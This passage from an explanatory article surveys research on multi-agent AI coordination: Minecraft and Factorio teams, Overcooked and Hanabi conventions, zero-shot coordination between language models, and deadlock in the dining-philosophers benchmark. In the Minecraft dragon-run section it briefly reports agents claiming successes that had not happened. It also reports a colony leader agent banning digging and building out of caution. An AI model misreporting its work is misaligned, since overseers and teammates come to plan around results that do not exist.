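Part of the fall may come from the harness, because an agent in MineCollab can talk to only one other agent at a time. With five agents, at most two of the ten possible pairs can talk at once, so news spreads slowly. Repeating the experiment with broadcast messages would show how much this matters.

Another of their experiments better isolates how the need to communicate affects success. In a variant of the cooking task, one agent had the recipe for a dish that its teammate had to cook, so the teammate had to ask for instructions. In the crafting task, the researchers blocked some agents' access to the plan so that they had to ask too. Success fell by more than 15% when agents had to pass on plans. The dishes and tools were no harder to make, so most of the drop probably comes from the extra communication.

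Later benchmarks make it harder for one capable agent to do all the work. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026), two agents start on opposite sides of a damaged gap and have a limited number of turns to build a path across. In another task, an agent may find a resource that only its partner can extract. *COOP²* (2026) uses a multi-agent version of Crafter, a simpler two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, and adds rules about which agents must take part in a task. If an agent cannot finish a task alone, success shows that the team combined its work, but not how much effort it wasted.

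### Four agents and a dragon

By October 2026, a small team of agents could pursue one goal for more than a day. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four agents in a new Minecraft world to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents controlled their players by writing short programs, talked through the game's chat and kept notes in a shared memory. Nobody assigned them roles or gave them a strategy. The agents killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they ran 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

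Ten minutes in, one agent proposed roles, and within a minute a teammate answered with a different plan. The team soon agreed that one agent would find food and beds, one would dig for diamonds, one would smelt iron and make tools, and one would prepare the portal to the Nether, a dangerous region they had to visit. They lit the portal after 1 hour and 42 minutes.

On average, each agent started a new program about every 2 minutes 20 seconds. Its three teammates would typically each have started one in that time too, so an agent's last look at the world was often out of date. The agents dealt with this partly by working in different places and partly by posting the coordinates of chests, portals and dangers. They sent only 229 messages, about one for every twelve programs, but these could have lasting effects. Nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about a quirk in the crafting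 command, and a helper function with the fix appears in 655 programs, including some by each of the four agents.

The agents' handling of dropped items shows that a good hand-off message gives both a location and a deadline. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender the team needed to open the final portal. Two agents told the nearest teammate exactly where the eyes lay and when they would vanish, and it collected them with two and a half minutes to spare. It might have arrived too late if they hadn't mentioned the deadline.

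The agents also corrected false reports. In one case an agent's program reported a success that had not happened, and the agent retracted the claim two minutes later. In another, an agent that had burned to death one second earlier reported returning with twelve blaze powder, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. If nobody corrects such a report, the other agents may plan around supplies that don't exist.

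This is a single run on Easy difficulty, without a run of the same agent alone for comparison, so it cannot show how much the team gained by having four members. Killing the dragon evidently does not require a team, since a lone agent run by Claude Opus 5 has also done it, on Normal difficulty and in about three hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. That agent had 37 ready-made tools, while the Gemini agents wrote their own, so the times do not show that teamwork slowed the Gemini agents down.

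### Fifty agents and one piece of bone meal

Studies of larger groups have produced striking stories but fewer useful measurements. *Project Sid* (2024) reported that agents in Minecraft formed professional identities, followed collective rules and used a legal system. Its metrics tracked progress towards this kind of civilisation, so a village could score well without producing more than the same agents would have produced separately.

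In autumn 2026, researchers from the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and from Olam Labs gave 50 agents run by GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft. The agents failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*. After zombies killed many of them on the first night, the survivors abandoned ambitious projects and became preoccupied with procedure. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

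According to Playground.ru's *Ученые поручили 50 агентам ИИ построить цивилизацию в Minecraft*, the agents first divided up the work under a leader, Ada, and collected a basic stock of wood in 90 seconds. Monsters killed 22 of them that night. On the third in-game day, Ada banned digging, long expeditions and construction and told everyone to stay in a lit shelter, where food ran short. When one agent ate bread that another had thrown to a teammate, the group investigated for three minutes and decided to pass food only through chests marked with the recipient's name.

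The named chests were a reasonable remedy, since they gave each piece of food an owner. The fertiliser operator was the same remedy, but it took more effort than it could possibly save, because a misused piece of bone meal sets back only one crop, once. The badly planned belt loses the team 20 ore a minute for as long as the factory runs, so preventing that loss soon makes up for a few minutes spent on an agreement.

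Even so, the fertiliser meeting cannot explain why the colony failed, because it used only 44 of the agents' 9,000 minutes, or about 0.5%. Ada's order to stop digging and building probably did more damage, because it imposed one agent's caution on the whole colony. Both accounts are second-hand and concern a single run. Neither compares the colony with a smaller one or with 50 agents working separately, so they give little basis for saying that 50 agents are too many.

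### Fixed roles and trade in Craftax

Al Omari and colleagues avoided conflict over jobs in Craftax-Coop by fixing the roles in advance, but the agents still had to learn to hand things over. An agent that needs something broadcasts a request, and a teammate has to respond with a give action within ten steps. Giving works at any distance, so agents don't have to walk to a chest or find a dropped item.

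Even with this simple exchange, most of the trained agents that Al Omari and colleagues watched died of thirst or hunger. The Miner and the Warrior depend on the Forager for food and water, but the benefit of a delivery, a teammate that stays alive, appears many steps later, so a learning agent has trouble connecting the two. When the researchers added a small immediate reward for gaining food or water and an equal penalty for losing it, returns rose noticeably. Some of the gain may come from the Forager looking after itself better, so the result does not prove that the agents learned to share.

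Stone swords are a clearer sign of trade, because the Warrior can make one only with stone from the Miner. Of the three training methods, one produced these swords fairly often, another less often and the third not at all. The roles and trading rules were the same each time, so giving agents complementary roles does not ensure that they learn to use them.

In Craftax-MA, where all agents have the same abilities, the average return per agent fell as the researchers added players. It fell more steeply when every agent received everybody's rewards than when each received only its own. With shared rewards, an agent is often rewarded for something it had no part in, which makes it harder to learn which of its own actions helped. But even with individual rewards, the collection of food, water and stone fell with more players, and Al Omari and colleagues suggest that competition for resources also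 contributed. These agents were trained from scratch, so the results don't show how language models would share the same world.

### Finding interference in a log

The problems in these studies and in the belt example fall into five groups by mechanism. A log of who did what, where and when should contain signs of each, although every sign can also have a harmless explanation.

| Mechanism | Sign in a log | Harmless explanation |
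|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | Two agents make the same item or structure, and one copy goes unused | The team wanted a spare |
| Blocked or dismantled structure | An agent removes or builds over a teammate's blocks, and someone later restores them | The team had agreed to alter the structure |
| Starved machine | A machine's input drops soon after a teammate connects to the same supply | The mine ran out |
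| Uncollected hand-off | An agent leaves an item for a teammate, who never picks it up | The item was a reserve |
| Half-finished state | A program crashes or an agent dies partway through a job, and nobody completes it | The agent plans to return |

Duplicated work is easy to miss because it produces no error message. If two agents cook the same stew, both stews turn out well, and the waste appears only when the team runs out of time for another dish. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes the same problem in coding, where planning agents unknowingly built the same idea in different places. A list of claimed jobs would prevent much of this, provided agents enter each job when they start it rather than when they finish.

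Interference is more visible when agents dismantle each other's work. In MineCollab's construction tasks, one agent would place a layer of stone and another would destroy it. White and colleagues saw agents undo earlier work more often in longer tasks, where they had more to remember. An agent that finds unfamiliar blocks on its site may take them for a mistake, as B did when it cleared A's smelter. A record of who placed each block, shown to any agent about to remove one, would at least prompt that agent to ask first.

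An action that is harmless when an agent works alone can do damage when it shares a base. In one example from release 0.3 of the Factorio Learning Environment, an agent found its own storage chests blocking the route of a belt. It emptied and removed two of them, and later removed a third for the same reason. This was a sensible repair because the chests were its own. Had they belonged to a teammate, the teammate would have lost its store of iron plates and the input to its machine.

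Chests also make starvation harder to spot. A machine fed from a full chest keeps running after the supply to the chest has dropped, so its output may not fall until long after the connection that caused the shortage. A researcher should therefore check the flow into the chest as well as the machine's output. The Factorio Learning Environment reports production and consumption rates, but to find which agent caused a drop, the researcher still has to compare its timing with the record of what each agent built.

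The log can show why a hand-off failed. The recipient may never have received a message, may have received one without a location, or may have arrived after someone else had taken the item, as happened with the bread in the 50-agent colony. Under some task rules, one missed hand-off can fail the whole task. One MineCollab cooking task requires all the food to end up with a single agent, so the team fails if it cooks every dish but forgets to pass one on.

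Half-finished states were common even in the successful dragon run. About 22% of the programs, or roughly 600, ended in an error. Programs that timed out could also leave code running in the background, where it might interfere with the same agent's next program, much as a teammate might. The agents built a counter that made leftover code stop itself, and 1,519 of their programs refer to it.

One mechanism often leads to another. A half-built smelter may look abandoned, so a teammate clears it and the owner rebuilds it. Treating each sign separately would count one mistake as three. A researcher can avoid this by tracing the chain back to the first action that went wrong and classifying the incident by that action.

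### Coordination or solo skill?

Some of these failures would have happened without any teammates. They can be identified by asking whether the action would have worked in the world as the agent last saw it. Each of the two furnace lines would have run at full capacity on an otherwise idle belt, so their failure is one of coordination. An agent that routes a belt through its own chests would have failed even when working alone, so the problem is its solo skill.

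Language models in early 2025 were seriously limited even when playing alone. Hopkins and colleagues found that the models showed promise on short tasks but were weak at spatial reasoning and at analysing errors. When asked to build the largest possible factory, they failed at complex automation such as making electronic circuits. A tangled factory built by two such agents is therefore poor evidence that they can't cooperate. By September 2025, models were solving some of the harder factory tasks, but their mean error rates still ranged from 23% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 41% for Grok 4. Nearly all of Claude's errors came from misjudging the state of the game, and none came from faulty Python syntax.

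In Craftax, too, most of the shortfall in reward existed even without teammates. The best lone agent known to Al Omari and colleagues earned only 18% of the maximum reward in the original game, and their agents in Craftax-MA earned less than 15% at every team size.

A rough calculation shows that MineCollab offers better evidence of a separate coordination problem. Suppose a pair succeeds 90% of the time and fails only through independent mistakes by its members. Each agent must then succeed with probability $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$, and a team of five would succeed with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. White and colleagues saw success fall below 0.30. Suppose instead that mistakes arise between agents, and that each pair avoids a clash 90% of the time. A team of five has ten pairs, so it would succeed with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, which is much closer to the observed rate.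 The calculation uses the highest and lowest success rates from a range of models and tasks, so it can't establish the cause, but it suggests that individual errors would not account for the whole drop.

Even so, the two kinds of skill overlap. An agent that keeps poor track of the world will misplace its own belts when playing alone and destroy its teammates' walls when playing in a team. The weakness does more harm in a team because the world changes faster. Some measures of cooperation cannot separate the two skills at all. In a multi-agent version of Crafter, *LLM-Powered Decentralized Generative Agents with Adaptive Hierarchical Knowledge Graph for Cooperative Planning* (2025) uses the number of steps an agent takes to craft items as an indirect sign of cooperation, but a team of good solo players could score well on this while largely ignoring one another.

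In the 2026 dragon run, the most obvious failures were individual. Monsters caused most of the deaths, and many programs crashed. The agents' messages and shared notes helped them recover from losses, but there was no solo run to show how many of those losses a lone agent would have avoided.

Developers have also begun to train models to work together. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue goals together. He called this behaviour very difficult to train. An earlier result from MineCollab shows that even a little team experience can help. White and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on successful runs by teams of a larger one, and its crafting score rose from 0 to 0.28.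 The examples also taught it the game's commands, so part of the gain is solo skill. The rest may depend on having teammates with the same habits, since the model learned from teams made up of copies of one model.

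## Conventions, and partners an agent has not met

Some team habits are useful only because everyone shares them. For example, two agents walking towards each other through a mine tunnel can pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, but otherwise they collide.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

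A convention is one of several equally good ways to act together, and it works only if everyone follows it. Keeping left is a convention, and so is keeping right. Agents cannot choose between them from the payoffs alone, because swapping "left" and "right" leaves the payoff table unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for one side applies equally to the other.

If A keeps left with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, they pass each other with probability

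$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

An agent that chooses its side by coin toss passes its partner half the time, whatever the partner does. Two agents that each keep left 90% of the time pass each other 82% of the time. If one of them instead keeps right 90% of the time, they pass only 18% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. People often choose a side using something outside the payoffs, such as a painted arrow or the local traffic rules. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point.

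### Two cooks in one kitchen

The best-known test of conventions is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. Coordination Ring, one of the five kitchens, repeats the tunnel problem because the cooks walk round a central counter and get in each other's way unless both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise.

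The 2019 experiments set the pattern for later work. The researchers trained some agents by self-play, some within a population of agents, and some with a model of a human partner. They had recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and built this model from part of the recordings. They then paired all three kinds of agents with a second human model, built from the remaining recordings, and measured the reward over 400 steps.

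The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners like themselves. They did much worse with the simulated human, and struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents trained with a human model beat both other kinds in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned to work around their partner's habits.

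In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would travel in one direction for a given part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and stood waiting for soup from it while a person filled the bottom pot.

Self-play had produced strong players of Go and other competitive games. When a game is zero-sum, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent gains from the opponent's mistakes. Self-play fails here because the players share a common interest, so an agent that relies on a perfect partner loses reward when the partner does something else. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, such an agent expects a reward of 8 and gets 1.

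### Removing arbitrary conventions in training

Agents that trained separately but must work together can avoid strategies that need an arbitrary convention. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine, but a stranger can't know which. If both pick at random among the nine, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the only one that stands out, so both should pull it for a certain 0.9.

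Their training method, other-play, leads agents to this choice. It works as follows:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling it that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers.
2. At the start of each training game, each agent gets its own random relabelling. The lever that one agent sees as number 3 may be number 7 for its partner.
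3. The agents play and receive the usual reward, and training strengthens whatever earned it.
4. The next game uses new relabellings, so a habit such as "always pull number 3" rarely produces a match. Pulling the 0.9 lever works every time.

Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest return $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-play instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

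where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after a random relabelling. Other-play cannot solve the tunnel game, because left and right are the only options and every policy averages one half. It helps when the game offers a good strategy that does not depend on labels.

Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other hints about colour or number. Agents that train together can make a hint stand for something unrelated, such as "discard your first card". Shuffling the colours separately for each player makes most such codes useless. The researchers trained twelve agents with each method and paired them up.

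| Training method | With its training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with card prediction and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column gives almost no indication of the failure in the second. On its own, an extra task of predicting whether cards were playable helped slightly more than other-play did.

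In a small trial, 20 members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting settings. Its high score with those agents was therefore a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

Other-play requires the designer to supply the symmetries, and finding them is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) uses learned symmetries in Hanabi and includes equivalences beyond relabelling. Even with a complete list of symmetries, other-play can leave some choices arbitrary. In a two-round lever game in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), two agents that match in the first round can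 both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan is optimal under other-play, but an agent that repeats will fail to match a partner that switches.

### One partner, many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained on many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of working together. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agents trained only by self-play, in kitchens where software moved the pots, onions, dishes and delivery points and sometimes rotated the whole layout. The software could produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. A rule such as "fetch an onion if the pot needs one" still works when the layout changes, unlike "go to the third square from the left".

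The first test of the method used a small grid where two agents had to reach different goal squares. Cross-environment agents, which were trained on varied grids, scored 0.931 with new partners on a grid they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for an ideal player. In a harder version, where each agent saw only a three-by-three patch, cross-environment agents scored 0.74 with new partners, compared with 0.61 for agents trained with a population of partners and 0.03 for ordinary self-play agents.

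In Overcooked, the researchers kept the five original kitchens out of training. The cross-environment agents still worked better with new partners there than agents that had trained in those kitchens. In 100 other unfamiliar kitchens, agents trained with two leading single-kitchen methods scored zero. Agents from separate training runs could still score well together because they had all happened to learn the same convention, such as always going clockwise. The researchers therefore also paired agents from different training methods, and the cross-environment agents still did well.

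The results with 80 people were more mixed. In two of the original kitchens, cross-environment agents scored higher than agents trained with a population of partners, but lower than E3T, a single-kitchen method that adds randomness to the training partner's behaviour. People still rated the cross-environment agents as the most enjoyable and least frustrating partners, and collided with them least. Jha and colleagues think these agents learned a general norm of getting out of the way, which can lower the score if the person is playing badly.

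Training with a variety of partners can also work well when the kitchen is known. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained on deliberately different conventions. With 25 people in Coordination Ring, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner. But when Jha and colleagues combined changing kitchens with E3T's randomised partners, the score in the original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suspect this harder training needs larger networks and more time.

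### What language models bring to the kitchen

A language model knows about kitchens and traffic rules before the game starts, so it might already share many conventions with a stranger. Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Coordination*, a benchmark published at a conference in 2025, tested models in Overcooked, Hanabi and two chase games. The models are now old, so the results serve mainly as a baseline for later work. These are the Overcooked scores of agents playing with partners of their own kind:

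| Kitchen | Self-play training | Population training | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 198.8 | 216.9 | 173.3 |
| Coordination Ring | 190.8 | 173.8 | 140.0 |
| Forced Coordination | 151.9 | 169.5 | 180.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 122.3 | 140.1 | 160.0 |

GPT-4-turbo also led in the fifth kitchen, with 260, although it had no training in the game. But its harness turned a command such as "pick up onion" into a series of steps, while the trained agents had to choose every step. GPT-4-turbo fell furthest behind in Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to agree on a direction.

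Agashe and colleagues report that language-model agents, unlike agents trained by self-play, coped well with unfamiliar partners. The harness may partly explain this, because it gave the model a description of the game that included its conventions. The models struggled more when they had to work out what a partner believed or intended, as in Hanabi. On 198 multiple-choice questions drawn from the four games, they were best at understanding the environment and weaker at reading a partner's intentions. Most were worse still at choosing the next joint move.

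### A light that means cat or dog

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested more recent models in a game with two equally good conventions. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Both players can also back out for a small reward.

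"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good codes. If $c$ is the probability that Bob reads the signal as Alice intends, signalling earns on average

$$10c - 10(1-c) = 20c - 10$$

Removing the wall guarantees $10 - 5 = 5$ points, so signalling is better only if $c$ is above 0.75. Strangers who choose a code at random have $c = 0.5$ and average 0 points by signalling.

Pairs of different models nevertheless scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged that the choice of code was arbitrary, then turned the light on for a cat. GPT-5.2 decided that the light most naturally meant a dog. More capable models did not reliably do better. The small Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on for either animal. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed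 it much less often than GPT-5.2.

Names and word order can act as focal points that sometimes help language models coordinate. In one small card game, models agreed on a code by following alphabetical order and outscored algorithms that ignore labels. But alphabetical order depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, while in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so two agents reading the same game in different languages could adopt opposite codes.

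The researchers then added a shared principle to every agent's prompt, telling it to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The aim is much the same as that of other-play, but this method needs no retraining or list of symmetries. The models now consistently removed the wall. Across nine games, the principle reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The drawback was that agents kept choosing the safe option in games where they could have developed a convention while playing.

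### Copies that cannot exchange messages

Agents might avoid these misunderstandings by playing only with copies of themselves. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested copies in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026), telling each agent that the other players were running the same model. The copies shared no memory, could not send messages and chose simultaneously in a single round. The study covered thirteen models and about 53,000 games. Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, were commercial systems accessed online. The other eleven were small open-weight models, which anyone can download.

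The baseline is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The tunnel game has three: both keep left, both keep right, or both toss a coin. The researchers used the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest total payoff, which here is the coin toss. If $a$ is the pair's total payoff, $N$ the baseline, $O$ the best possible total and $W$ the worst, the score is

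$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a \ge N \\[2ex] \dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a < N \end{cases}$$

A score of 1 is the best possible result, 0 matches the baseline and −1 is the worst. A pair that passes in the tunnel 80% of the time scores 0.6.

The random-play baseline is easier to beat with more options. With ten equally good choices, random play matches only 10% of the time, so a pair that matches half the time scores 0.44. With two choices, the same success rate scores 0. Scores stayed fairly stable as the researchers increased the options from two to ten, but the copies did not necessarily match equally often.

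In the two-player games, most models beat the baseline in most types of game. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven scored types. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. The open-weight models Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in two games that reward players for making the same cooperative choice. But several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 where players had to choose different actions.

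The team games had two teams of two or three agents, and the payoff depended on how many agents in each team chose each action. With two actions, the best score in the coordination game was 0.13, and most models fell below the baseline. With three actions, most scores were between −0.07 and −0.26. Every model scored near or above the baseline only in a game where each team had to reach a target number. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that it is harder for an agent to predict how several teammates will split between the actions than to match a single partner. They left the two commercial models out of the team games because of the cost, so these results may not apply to stronger models.

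### Do identical agents coordinate best?

A little algebra shows why being alike helps in one kind of game and hurts in the other. Suppose two copies receive the same information and each chooses left with probability $p$, independently of the other. Then

$$P(\text{same}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(\text{different}) = 2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When the copies must match, as in the tunnel, any shared preference improves on a coin toss, and one they always follow makes them match every time. The same preference hurts them when they must differ. If there are two ore patches with room for one miner each, copies that both prefer the left patch will keep arriving there together. Unless they have a way to tell themselves apart, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which sends them to different patches half the time.

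GPT-5.6 Luna nevertheless scored at least 0.86 in the game where players had to differ, so something must have distinguished the two copies. The most likely explanation is that the researchers ran one as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. The copies could then always differ by following the rule "Player 1 takes the first option and Player 2 the second". This rule is a convention because the reverse assignment would work equally well. Many of the open-weight models apparently failed to use it.

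Matching also requires a model to make the same choice each time, and a model may not. When Hayler and colleagues told agents in the cat-and-dog game that their partner was an identical copy, coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Instead it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it was. Gemini 3 Pro used one code consistently and coordinated well with itself even without being told about its partner.

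Sinishaw and colleagues told every agent in the prompt that it was playing with copies of itself, so their study cannot show whether this information helped. To find out, they would have to run the same games without that sentence, and with a different model as the partner. Agents trained by the same method can also differ from each other, as did the self-play agents that averaged 2.52 points together in Hanabi, because each had learned its own conventions.

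## When several agents claim the same thing at once

Contention occurs when several agents claim the same limited thing at the same time. It can waste time without using up the resource, as when two miners keep walking to the same ore patch. The delay is often short. If A and B both bring ore to a smelter that takes one load at a time, B waits its turn. In congestion, so many agents use something at once that each gets less out of it, as when ten carts crowd into one tunnel. In a deadlock, each agent holds something that another needs, and none can proceed until one of them releases what it holds. For example, A has the only cart and won't give it up until it has smelted its ore, while B has filled the smelter and needs the cart to empty it.

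None of this destroys the resource. The smelter works again as soon as A lends B the cart, whereas an orchard that agents have stripped stays bare after they leave. The agents lose time and leave capacity unused, so a better way of taking turns can restore full output without new equipment.

### Ten agents and room for five

Suppose a workshop has five benches and ten agents that want to use them. Every hour, each agent asks for a bench with probability one half, without knowing what the others will do. If $X$ is the number that ask, the chance of an overload is

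$$P(X > 5) = \frac{210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1}{1024} \approx 0.377$$

The workshop is therefore overloaded in 37.7% of hours and has spare benches in another 37.7%. In the remaining 24.6%, exactly five agents ask for a bench.

If the agents all reason alike, one coin toss in effect decides for all ten, so they overload the workshop half the time and leave it empty the other half. Average demand is five whether agents choose independently or identically, so a researcher who looks only at the average will miss the problem. If the workshop seats five agents and turns the rest away, independent agents fill 4.4 benches on average and identical ones fill 2.5. If an overload stops everyone from working, independent agents fill 2.5 on average and identical ones fill none.

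Most real groups fall between these extremes. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance of demand when $N$ agents each ask with probability $p$ and any two agents' choices have correlation $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]$$

For the workshop, the variance is 2.5 with independent agents and 25 with identical ones. A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the variance for independent agents, to 4.75. Ideally, the variance would be zero, which happens when $\rho = -1/9$. A rota achieves this by sending agents 1 to 5 in even hours and agents 6 to 10 in odd hours, so exactly five turn up every time. But a rota needs some way to tell the agents apart, which identical agents lack.

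### Five philosophers and two cures

Dijkstra's philosophers have a harder problem than the agents in the workshop, because each needs two things at once. At the start, all five see a free fork on either side, and all take the one on the right. Each then finds that a neighbour has taken the fork on its left. None of them can eat until one of them puts a fork down.

Better reasoning doesn't solve this if all the philosophers reason in the same way. Suppose they are identical, never choose at random and start in the same position. They all make the same move, which puts them in the same position again, so they repeat the pattern. All five can't eat at once, because that would take ten forks and they have only five, so nobody eats. *LoopBench* (2025), which tests language-model agents arranged in rings, leaves deterministic greedy rules out of its comparison because they provably fail there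 for a related reason.

One standard solution is to fix the order in which agents claim resources. If the forks are numbered 1 to 5, each philosopher must take the lower-numbered of their two forks first. The philosopher between forks 5 and 1 and the neighbour between forks 1 and 2 then both reach for fork 1, and only one gets it. If the neighbour does, fork 5 stays free for the philosopher who already holds fork 4. Anyone holding one fork and waiting for another is waiting for a higher-numbered one, so the philosophers can't all be waiting for each other, because the numbers would have to keep rising all the way round the table.

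The other solution is to break the symmetry, so that the philosophers don't all act alike. One of them might always start with the left fork while the others start with the right, which rules out a standstill. Or each might wait a random time before reaching for a fork. Random delays only make a standstill unlikely, but nobody has to choose the exception in advance.

### Five models at the table

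In DPBench, Hasan and BusiReddyGari told five language-model agents the rules and asked them to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible and share them fairly. Each could see only its own two forks. In simultaneous play, all five chose at once. In sequential play, they acted one at a time and could see whether their neighbours had just taken a fork. The table gives deadlock rates with 95% intervals, from 20 episodes for the first three models and 30 for the rest.

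| Player | Deadlock, simultaneous | Meals per step, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.446 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 0.455 | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 0.437 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0.271 | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
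| Random play | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0.303 | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |

In simultaneous play, every model deadlocked more often than random play did, although for GPT-5.2 the difference could be chance. For example, in a transcript from a smaller table, three GPT-5.2 agents each decided to follow a consistent order and picked up the fork on their right, which deadlocked them immediately. They had misapplied the classical solution, which requires all agents to follow the same order of forks, not to start with the same hand.

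Random play is still inefficient, since the three models with the lowest deadlock rates all ate more meals per step. However, an episode stops when deadlock occurs, and the benchmark divides the meals by the steps played up to then. A group that eats four meals in eight steps and then deadlocks scores 0.5, the same as a group that keeps eating at that rate. On a shared base, the time lost after the deadlock would also matter.

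### What ended Gemini's deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the prompt, the messages and the memory for Gemini 2.5 Flash, always with five philosophers who acted simultaneously.

| Condition | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 |
| Rules only, no stated goals | 100.0% (83.9–100.0) | 0.000 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85.0% (64.0–94.8) | 0.146 |
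| Memory of the last five steps | 90.0% (69.9–97.2) | 0.272 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.532 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.585 |
| Advice to wait now and then | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.275 |
| Odd-even rule for the first fork | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.733 |

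One round of messages made no measurable difference for Gemini, and for GPT-5.2 it seems to have made things worse, with deadlocks in 65% of 20 episodes. Each agent sent its message along with its action, so its neighbours read "I will take my left fork" only after it had acted. Agents also often did something other than what they had announced. With three rounds, agents exchanged all their messages before acting, so they could still change their plans. The two conditions therefore differ in timing as well as in the number of messages, and a single round before the action would show which matters.

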